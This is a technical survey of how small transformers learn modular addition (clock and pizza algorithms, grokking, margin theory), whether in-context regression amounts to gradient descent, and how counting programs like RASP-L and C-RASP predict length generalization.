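For 3 + 5, the cosine identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the sine identity gives 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The identities require products, which attention can compute because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Two of the network's four heads computed these products.

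The output layer compares the result with the angle of each candidate answer c. One more identity turns the comparison into the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, there are only three different frequencies:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
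| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer here, but with larger p its lead over the nearest wrong answers becomes very small. For p = 113 and frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies separates it clearly from the right one. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used three or four frequencies each, and the set of frequencies differed from run to run.

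### Evidence from interventions

Weights and activations throughout the network varied periodically with the inputs, which was the first clue to how it worked. Nanda and colleagues then tested their explanation by altering the network.

The algorithm needs only ten directions between the feed-forward layer and the output, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing these ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only the ten directions and removing everything else halved the original loss. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%.

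This is much stronger evidence than the attention maps for brackets provided. The interventions cover most of the network, and the removed parts were slightly harmful. The evidence is strongest for the final step, in which the network scores the candidates. It was harder to establish how the earlier layers produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle, and later disputes are mostly about that.

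### Progress before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while test accuracy appears flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed.

During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general algorithm. Test loss dropped suddenly only in a third phase, from 9,400 to about 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

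The abrupt jump therefore followed a long gradual change. However, the researchers could compute these measures only after they knew which frequencies the final network used, and the measures do not predict when the jump will happen.

Later work supports the role of weight decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) treats the period after memorisation as a search for smaller weights among those that fit the training data perfectly. In a simulation of this process that kept training loss at exactly zero, the model generalised after about 1,000 steps and learned circular representations.

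He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a more detailed order of events in a network without attention, trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23. The network first memorised training pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it learned those later.

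### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change to the transformer can lead to a different algorithm. They called the method of adding angles the clock. They then trained a transformer with fixed, equal attention weights on addition modulo p = 59. Such attention cannot multiply the two inputs, so it can only add or average their vectors.

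The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. If the points are at angles x and y, the average lies on the line through the centre at angle (x + y)/2, at a distance |cos((x − y)/2)| from the centre. The network still has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the pizza, since each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its score for candidate c is

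|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second is the clock's score. For p = 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, while the pizza's scores are 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Other frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

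The trained network showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors depended on the difference between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Ordinary transformers mostly lacked this dependence on the difference.

The researchers then varied the attention continuously between fixed and ordinary. As it got closer to ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. Both kinds of network had perfect accuracy, so test scores could not distinguish them.

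Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, but some of the other embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms that use these embeddings for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes circles as a robust regularity and cites seven studies. If the literature concentrates on networks that people can explain, circles may look more universal than they are.

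### Attempts to unify the algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime p can't be split into smaller factors like this. Instead, the neurons for each frequency respond to a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and the overlap of several such sets identifies the answer.

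They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose every wrong answer must score at least 10% lower than the right one. By their formula, 6 random frequencies achieve this with a probability of at least 90% for a modulus of 113, and 13 are enough for a modulus of a million. In trained transformers, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same frequency. This is good evidence that the networks share building blocks. The claim that they share an algorithm is weaker, because the algorithm's definition leaves open how a network combines the waves, and the clock and the pizza differ in that step. McCracken and colleagues compare such differences to those between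 two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the pure clock does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both ordinary transformers and those with fixed attention, these inputs mostly formed the disc that comes from adding points on a circle. They found the same disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock.

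The paper also proves that the clock is impossible if every neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with suitably distributed phases. But the clock needs products of waves, so the impossibility follows mostly from this assumption. The paper reports that some neurons in ordinary transformers also receive a wave in *a* + *b*, which the assumption excludes.

Its statistics do not show that the two designs are the same either. Neurons in the two designs responded most strongly at similar locations, though the difference was statistically significant. On gradient symmetricity, which measures whether small changes to the two input vectors affect the scores in the same way, the paper's table labels the difference "very strong". The two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates and weight decay, and both trained on 90% of the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30%.

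The later papers conflict with the 2023 analysis partly because they measured something different. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the outputs of neurons, while the later papers fitted formulas to the inputs. A neuron can receive a sum and still produce a product. Squaring u + v, for instance, gives the term 2uv, and ReLU has a similar effect. The evidence now suggests that ordinary transformers rely on addition more than the clock account implied, with attention contributing some multiplication. It supports the claim that all these networks run one algorithm only if "algorithm" means just the general template.

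### What the largest margin requires

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain why training a simpler network leads to waves. The margin on one input is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. Larger weights can inflate any margin, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size.

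The network has one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron has a weight u_a for every possible first number, a weight v_b for every second number and a weight w_c for every answer, and adds (u_a + v_b)²w_c to the score of c. If the layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- The weights u, v and w of each neuron are waves of a single frequency, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w.
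- Every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first replaces the highest wrong score with the average wrong score, so it can treat each neuron separately. A neuron's contribution to this average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w. The contribution is therefore largest when all the neuron's weight is in one frequency. If the neuron's fixed total of squared weights is split equally between two frequencies, each term is (1/2)^1.5 = 0.35 of the單-frequency term, and the two add up to 0.71 of the original contribution.

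The second property follows from returning to the highest wrong score, which equals the average only if all wrong answers tie, as they do in the last column of the table for p = 7. Frequency 1 alone gives a margin of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The margin per frequency rises to 0.80 with frequencies 1 and 2, and to 1.17 with all three. The theorem measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes (the L₂,₃ norm). A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size, so spreading the same total over more neurons does not reduce their combined output.

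An older theorem connects this to training by showing that if the training loss includes a penalty on the weights, the weights that minimise the loss approach the largest margin as the penalty goes to zero. When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks by gradient descent, the networks approached the predicted margin, with almost exactly one frequency per neuron. In networks with ReLU and an ordinary penalty, one frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's strength.

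The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied differs from this network in several ways:

| | Network in the theorem | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | Four heads |
| Nonlinear function | Square | ReLU |
| Inputs | A separate weight for each number | Learned embeddings |
| Training data | All pairs | 30% of pairs |
| Penalty on weights | L₂,₃ norm, approaching zero | Ordinary weight decay of fixed strength |
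| Frequencies for p = 113 | All 56 | Three to five |

In the last row, the theorem and the experiments disagree. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without learned embeddings do use all the frequencies, and that adding either learned embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a few. They say they do not know why. One possible reason is that an embedding adds another set of weights to the product, so under ordinary weight decay a frequency's contribution can grow faster than its penalty. This would favour a few strong frequencies over many weak ones.

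As the row on training data shows, the theorem covers networks trained on every pair. That leaves no unseen pairs, so the theorem cannot explain why, in grokking, a network that has seen 30% of the addition table gets the rest right.

### How training selects a frequency

The margin theorem describes the best weights but not how training reaches them. He et al. analysed the training of a similar network that uses the same weights for both inputs. They used gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and again trained on every pair of inputs.

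At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the gap between twice the input phase and the output phase. While all the weights are small, they obey approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

and D moves towards zero, where the phases satisfy the relation in the margin theorem. No frequency affects another at this stage, so each neuron holds a race. Once D is zero and α and β have settled into a fixed ratio, each strength grows in proportion to its own square. A frequency that is then 10% ahead is twice as strong as its rival by the time it has grown tenfold, and eleven times as strong by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

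He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate. They proved that if all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest phase gap dominates. They also showed that minimising the loss at this stage is approximately the same as maximising the average margin, which connects the competition between frequencies to the earlier theorem.

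The proofs cover only the early stage of training, when the network still gives all answers nearly equal probability. They also assume that the starting weights are very small and that the network uses the square in place of ReLU. An experiment by He and colleagues gives some support to this substitution. They trained a network with ReLU, and it still got every answer right when they replaced ReLU with the square or the absolute value. With a cube, its accuracy was 3.6%, about what guessing would achieve for p = 23.

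They also calculated the scores of an idealised final network with all frequencies and evenly spread phases. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the scores are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 3 and 6, and −1 for the rest. The false peaks at 3 and 6, which are 5 + 5 and 3 + 3 mod 7, come from a factor that depends on a − b. The pizza algorithm has such a factor too, because both add their inputs before doing anything else.

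*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes earlier theory for assuming from the outset that waves are the right way to describe the weights. It instead derives the selection of frequencies from statistics of the training data, for a two-layer network with learned embeddings trained on data with some wrong labels. This brings theory closer to the transformers in one respect, but none of these proofs includes attention. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that one-layer transformers can learn to add as many as five numbers, and it calls a theoretical account of how transformers do modular addition an open challenge.

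### Why proof and experiment agree here

Theory and experiment agree that each neuron specialises in waves of one frequency and that the neurons' phases line up. They agree less well on how many frequencies a network uses, and no theorem yet predicts when a trained transformer will behave more like the Clock algorithm or the Pizza algorithm.

The agreement comes largely from the task. Adding 1 to both a and c leaves every correct equation correct, and waves are the natural functions for a problem with this symmetry. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network, which has a quite different design, also relies on a few frequencies. Researchers have since found similar features in language models.

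The inputs are also few enough to list. Nanda and colleagues could check all 12,769 pairs, so for their network there was no gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy. Others have since proved accuracy bounds for such networks without running every input. Because their network had only 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues could also examine each one individually, but the analysis still took a lot of manual work.

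Analyzing networks trained on other tasks also depends on knowing the right mathematics in advance. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations because some have no known formula of this kind. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Fourier account to other groups, including permutations, by replacing rotations of a circle with matrices. A version of the margin theorem for groups predicts features that match this account. Yet Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm, based on dividing the permutations into subsets called cosets.

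## Linear regression in the prompt: from a proof about small models to a claim about large ones

A network trained on modular addition can do only that task, but a large language model can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model such as GPT-3 continues with "dog". This example doesn't show whether the model learned the task from the prompt or recognised one from its training.

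Linear regression makes the question easier to test. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each x is a list of d numbers, and each y is the dot product w·x, where w is a hidden list of numbers fixed for each prompt. The model has to predict y for a new x. The standard method, least squares, picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, d examples are generally enough to find w exactly.

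One influential explanation of in-context learning is that a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, with its layers taking the place of training steps. Theorists have proved a version of this for very small models. Their proofs don't establish whether large language models do the same, and the most direct test so far counts against the strongest form of the claim.

### Matching least squares

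In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on 32 million regression prompts with d = 20, each using a new random rule. They measured squared error on a scale where always answering 0 scores about 1. After 20 examples, least squares had no error and the transformer had an error of 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 after 40 examples.

Memorised rules can't explain this, because even the best match among 32 million random rules would give an error of about 0.2. Another model trained on only 10,000 different rules did about as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

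The researchers also tried simpler methods. One estimates w by averaging the products y_i x_i over the examples, and it did far worse than the transformer. The later proofs are about this method.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose we run gradient descent on the n examples in a prompt, starting from the guess w = 0. The loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and its gradient at w = 0 is −(1/n) Σ y_i x_i. One step of size η therefore gives the rule w₁ = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i. Its prediction for a new input x is

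prediction = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. If the keys are the x_i, the query is x and the values are ηy_i/n, its output is exactly this prediction. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) published this construction. It puts each x_i and y_i in one token, so the key and query weights only have to copy the x part and the value weights the y part.

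For example, let the rule be w = (2, 1) and the new input be (3, 1), so the right answer is 7. The prompt contains two examples, and η is 1.

| Example x_i | y_i | x_i · x | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The products add up to 18, and dividing by 2 gives a prediction of 9. One step overshoots here because the two inputs point in similar directions and the method counts their shared part twice. With many random inputs, the directions balance out and the prediction improves.

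More layers can correct the error. In the construction, each layer also subtracts the latest step's predictions from the y_i. The first step gives w₁ = (2.5, 1.5), which predicts 2.5 and 4 for the two examples, leaving remainders of −0.5 and −1. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and adds (−0.5 × 3 − 1 × 4)/2 = −2.75, lowering the prediction to 6.25. A third layer brings it to 7.125, and further layers approach 7, the least-squares answer.

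### What training finds

The construction is an expressivity result, so it doesn't show that training finds these weights. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether it does by training one linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples and d = 10. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the weights matched too, and averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. This match is good evidence about the layer's mechanism.

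The match was looser in larger models. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, so the researchers had to describe them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer. For five layers, GD++ needed ten extra tuned parameters, and simple averaging of the weights no longer preserved the loss. Networks with softmax and layer normalisation matched the construction less well than those with linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

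In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that one linear-attention layer with the best possible weights carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning scales the step in each direction according to how widely the inputs vary in that direction. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved a similar result for noisy examples. They also showed that the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression when the y values in training come from certain nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks.

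These two papers identify the best weights without showing that training reaches them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, supplied that proof. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and each training prompt has N examples, training converges to a layer that takes one step of size

η = N/(N + d + 1)

The proof makes several assumptions:

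- The model is a single layer with one attention head, no softmax and no feed-forward part.
- The inputs are Gaussian with the same spread in every prompt, and each y is exactly w·x.
- Training has an unlimited supply of prompts, each with a new random rule.
- Training takes infinitely small steps from starting weights of a special form.

The result also gives such a layer's error on prompts of the training length, which is (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) on Garg and colleagues' scale. For d = 20 and N = 40 this is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the 12-layer transformer. The single layer would need prompts of about 35,000 examples to match that. The larger model must therefore be doing something much better than one gradient step.

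The layer's prediction also depends on the scale of the inputs. Doubling both example inputs in the table doubles their y values too, and the prediction for (3, 1) rises from 9 to 36. Least squares still gives 7. Zhang and colleagues proved that training the layer on prompts with different input spreads does not fix this. In one case, its average prediction was a third of the right answer. They also trained larger transformers with softmax. These tolerated moderate changes in spread but did worse than least squares when the changes were large.

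The theorems are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that certain weights with which the network performs several gradient steps are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero or can be made arbitrarily small. A critical point may not be the best solution, and training may not reach it. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the course of training in general settings as an open question.

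A transformer can also learn an algorithm other than the one it is trained to imitate. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves convergence for a single layer that learns to classify inputs. The training signal came from ordinary gradient descent, but the layer learned a version that normalises the gradient. The hypothesis that each transformer layer carries out one gradient step is still debated, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

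### The test on a language model

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task from the claim that this equivalence arises in models trained on ordinary text. The experiments described so far bear on the first claim, because their models were trained only on regression prompts.

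To test the second, Shen and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and four datasets for text-classification tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. They put one, two, four or eight labelled examples in the prompt and recorded the model's predictions. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it without examples in the prompt. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only the value weights of one layer, where earlier work suggested a smaller model might be hidden.

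The researchers compared prompting with gradient descent on accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. The two methods differed clearly on all three measures. Their lists of probable tokens differed more than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Prompting was usually more accurate. With eight examples, fine-tuning was 36% to 49% accurate, depending on the dataset. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.

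This is strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim that prompting has the same effect as fine-tuning on the examples. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network runs gradient descent on some smaller model inside it, because Shen and colleagues could not search every possible set of weights for such a model. They also ran fine-tuning for 200 passes through the examples, whereas a 32-layer network with one step per layer would take only 32 steps.

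Two of their other arguments have similar limits. The first is that LLaMA's predictions changed much more with the order of the examples than the fine-tuned models' did. Gradient descent on all the examples at once ignores their order, so LLaMA can't be doing exactly that. But least squares ignores order too, so this result counts against an exact version of either method. The second is that the construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the coordinates of the model's internal vectors would fill in those zeros without changing the algorithm.

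Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that work linking in-context learning to gradient descent in standard transformers has mostly used lists of input-output pairs, which are only a small part of what people give language models.

### Memorised rules and general methods

The convergence theorem assumes that every training prompt uses a new rule. If training repeats a limited set of rules, the model can instead memorise them and work out which one best fits the prompt.

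Suppose a model has memorised y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt comes from the new rule y = 5x, with noise of variance 0.25 in y. After the example (1, 5), the memorising method weights each known rule by e^(−(error)²/0.5), which is e^(−32) for y = x and e^(−8) for y = 3x. Almost all the weight therefore goes to y = 3x, and more examples strengthen that preference. The general method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero to allow for noise. It estimates a slope of 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and 20/4.25 = 4.7 after four copies of that example.

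In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on different numbers of rules, with d = 8 and up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 rules, the models behaved like the memorising method and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, they behaved increasingly like ridge regression.

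The researchers then increased the number of training prompts while keeping the set of rules fixed. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the extra prompts made the models more like the memorising method. Above the threshold, they made the models more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. So knowing which predictor fits the training data best is not enough to predict what a model will learn.

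The threshold roughly doubled when d rose from 8 to 16, and again when d rose from 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered it, though the models then performed worse. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Below the threshold, these small models first approached ridge regression during training and later moved away from it. Garg and colleagues' success with 10,000 rules may therefore depend partly on when they stopped training.

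*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers an explanation with two thresholds. The first depends on speed. Memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general method takes about the same time to develop, so with enough tasks the general method appears first. The second probably depends on capacity, because the model can store and retrieve only a limited number of separate tasks, and above that number memorising can't later replace the general method. This fits the lower threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in their smaller model, and the temporary approach to ridge regression below that threshold.

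The same two strategies also appear outside regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports them in three settings, including a classification task, and finds that models moved from one to the other as the number of training tasks grew.

The variety of training tasks also matters, not just their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each rule as a direction on a sphere and draws the training rules from a cap around one pole. Transformers trained on a small cap failed on rules near the opposite pole, but they succeeded when the cap reached about 120° from its own pole. This threshold hardly changed with d. Training on many similar tasks may therefore work less well than training on varied ones.

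Theorists can now calculate some of these transitions in simplified models. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses a method from statistical physics to predict how the performance gap between familiar and new tasks narrows as the tasks become more diverse, and its predictions agree with measurements of trained attention matrices. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) predicts that, as training continues, the loss on new tasks rises if the model was trained on few tasks and falls steadily if it was trained on many, and its simulations agree. These calculations address the case of a limited set of tasks, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

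These results are harder to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so nobody can yet say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

### What would support a claim about a deployed model

The theorems show that training on prediction alone can produce a learning algorithm that nobody programmed, and for one small network they specify the algorithm exactly. Measuring a deployed model's error on a stated distribution of prompts is enough to show that it does regression about as well as least squares. But researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to show that it uses gradient descent, because many gradient steps lead to the same answer as least squares.

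One useful test is to change a single y value and measure the effect on the prediction. For the two examples in the earlier table, the methods give different results:

| Method | Effect of raising y₁ by 1 | Effect of raising y₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.5 | 2 |
| Least squares | 2 | 1 |

The second example matters more after one gradient step, but the first matters more under least squares. A network that runs gradient descent should start with the one-step pattern and approach the least-squares pattern over its layers. To check this, researchers would have to find the current prediction in the residual stream after each layer and show, by replacing it, that later layers use it.

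In a language model, researchers would also have to identify the internal vectors that correspond to x and y. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map from a model's internal vectors to an algorithm's variables can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. The map should therefore be simple, fail on an untrained model, and work on tasks not used to fit it. The prompts should include ordinary instructions and text as well as lists of pairs.

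To claim that the model learns new tasks, researchers must also check that the test tasks were absent from its training data. Garg and colleagues could be sure of this because they generated every prompt themselves. For a language model, researchers could invent tasks, for instance by randomly assigning meaningless labels to categories. Success would show that the model had learned the labels from the prompt, though it might still be recognising a familiar kind of task, such as sorting text by topic.

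## Inputs longer than those seen in training: a theory that predicts experiments

Another way to ensure that a test input was absent from training is to make it longer than every training input. A model that stays correct on such inputs shows length generalisation. Testing on longer inputs also helps to distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that has learned a shortcut. For example, a model could compute the parity of strings of up to 50 bits by counting the ones and memorising which of the 51 possible counts are odd. It would be perfect at the training lengths but would have no memorised answer for a string with 57 ones.

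Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks but not others, and the usual measures of difficulty do not predict which. For example, they fail at copying a string of bits but succeed at tracking brackets nested twelve deep. A theory based on small counting programs now predicts most of these successes and failures, although its central theorem concerns an idealised learner that cannot be run in practice.

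### The conjecture about short programs

RASP (Weiss and colleagues, 2021) is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Some act on each position separately, and others gather information from earlier positions as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to operations they expected a transformer to learn, and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it cannot halve a position number, because position vectors that support halving up to position 20 may not support it at position 50.

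They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. They call the conjecture phenomenological, meaning that it predicts behaviour without claiming that the trained weights resemble the program. Their experiments fitted it:

| Task | RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
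|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copying distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | None found | Failed |
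| Addition | None found | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks differ in whether symbols repeat. If every symbol is distinct, the model can find where the symbol it has just written appeared earlier and copy the next one. In a string of a's and b's, the symbol it has just written appeared earlier in many places, so the model has to keep track of its exact position in the string.

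Failing to find a short program is a weak basis for a theory, since the result depends on how hard the researchers looked. Zhou and colleagues got better evidence by changing the format of the hard tasks. They labelled the digits of each number and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9. This version has a short program, because each step needs only the matching digits and the previous carry. Once the training lengths exceeded 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the answer in the usual order, the program is much longer, and models failed on those sums until the researchers put more long carries into the training data. For parity, writing out the steps with similar labels also let models generalise to 50 bits in most runs, after training on a little over 35.

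### A program that counts brackets

Proving that a task has no program requires a precisely defined programming language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP, a counting-based language that Yang and Chiang had introduced earlier that year. The following C-RASP program checks whether a string with one kind of bracket is balanced. It computes each line at every position and takes its answer from the last position.

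1. opens = the number of "(" so far
2. closes = the number of ")" so far
3. bad = closes is greater than opens
4. errors = the number of positions so far at which bad is true
5. accept = errors is 0, and opens equals closes

On the string "())(" it computes:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
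| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because of the error at position 3. Majority needs only two counts and a comparison.

A transformer can run such a program on inputs of any length. As in the earlier constructions for majority and nested brackets, attending equally to all tokens so far gives each count divided by the number of those tokens. If the start symbol counts as a token, the fractions for opens and closes at position 3 are 1/4 and 2/4. Comparing these fractions gives the same answer as comparing the counts, and the fractions stay between 0 and 1 however long the string is.

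Huang and colleagues also allowed C-RASP programs two kinds of test on positions. Periodic tests check, for example, whether a position is even, and local tests check what is a fixed distance back. They proved that no program computes parity, even with both kinds of test. Such programs also cannot decide whether the last nonblank symbol in a string of a's, b's and blanks is a b, although this task looks easier. Any number of blanks may follow that symbol, so a local test can miss it, and the numbers of a's and b's do not determine which came last.

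### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about a learner that, for each length n, receives the right answers for all strings of up to n/2 symbols. The learner then chooses a transformer that can take n symbols, fits all those answers and has nearly the lowest possible complexity score. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends on position. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n symbols, twice the training length.

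The proof works by elimination. A transformer that runs the C-RASP program has a score that stays below a fixed limit at every n, so the learner never has to choose one with a much higher score. Only finitely many algorithms have scores below that limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some string, and the learner discards it once the training data include strings of that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

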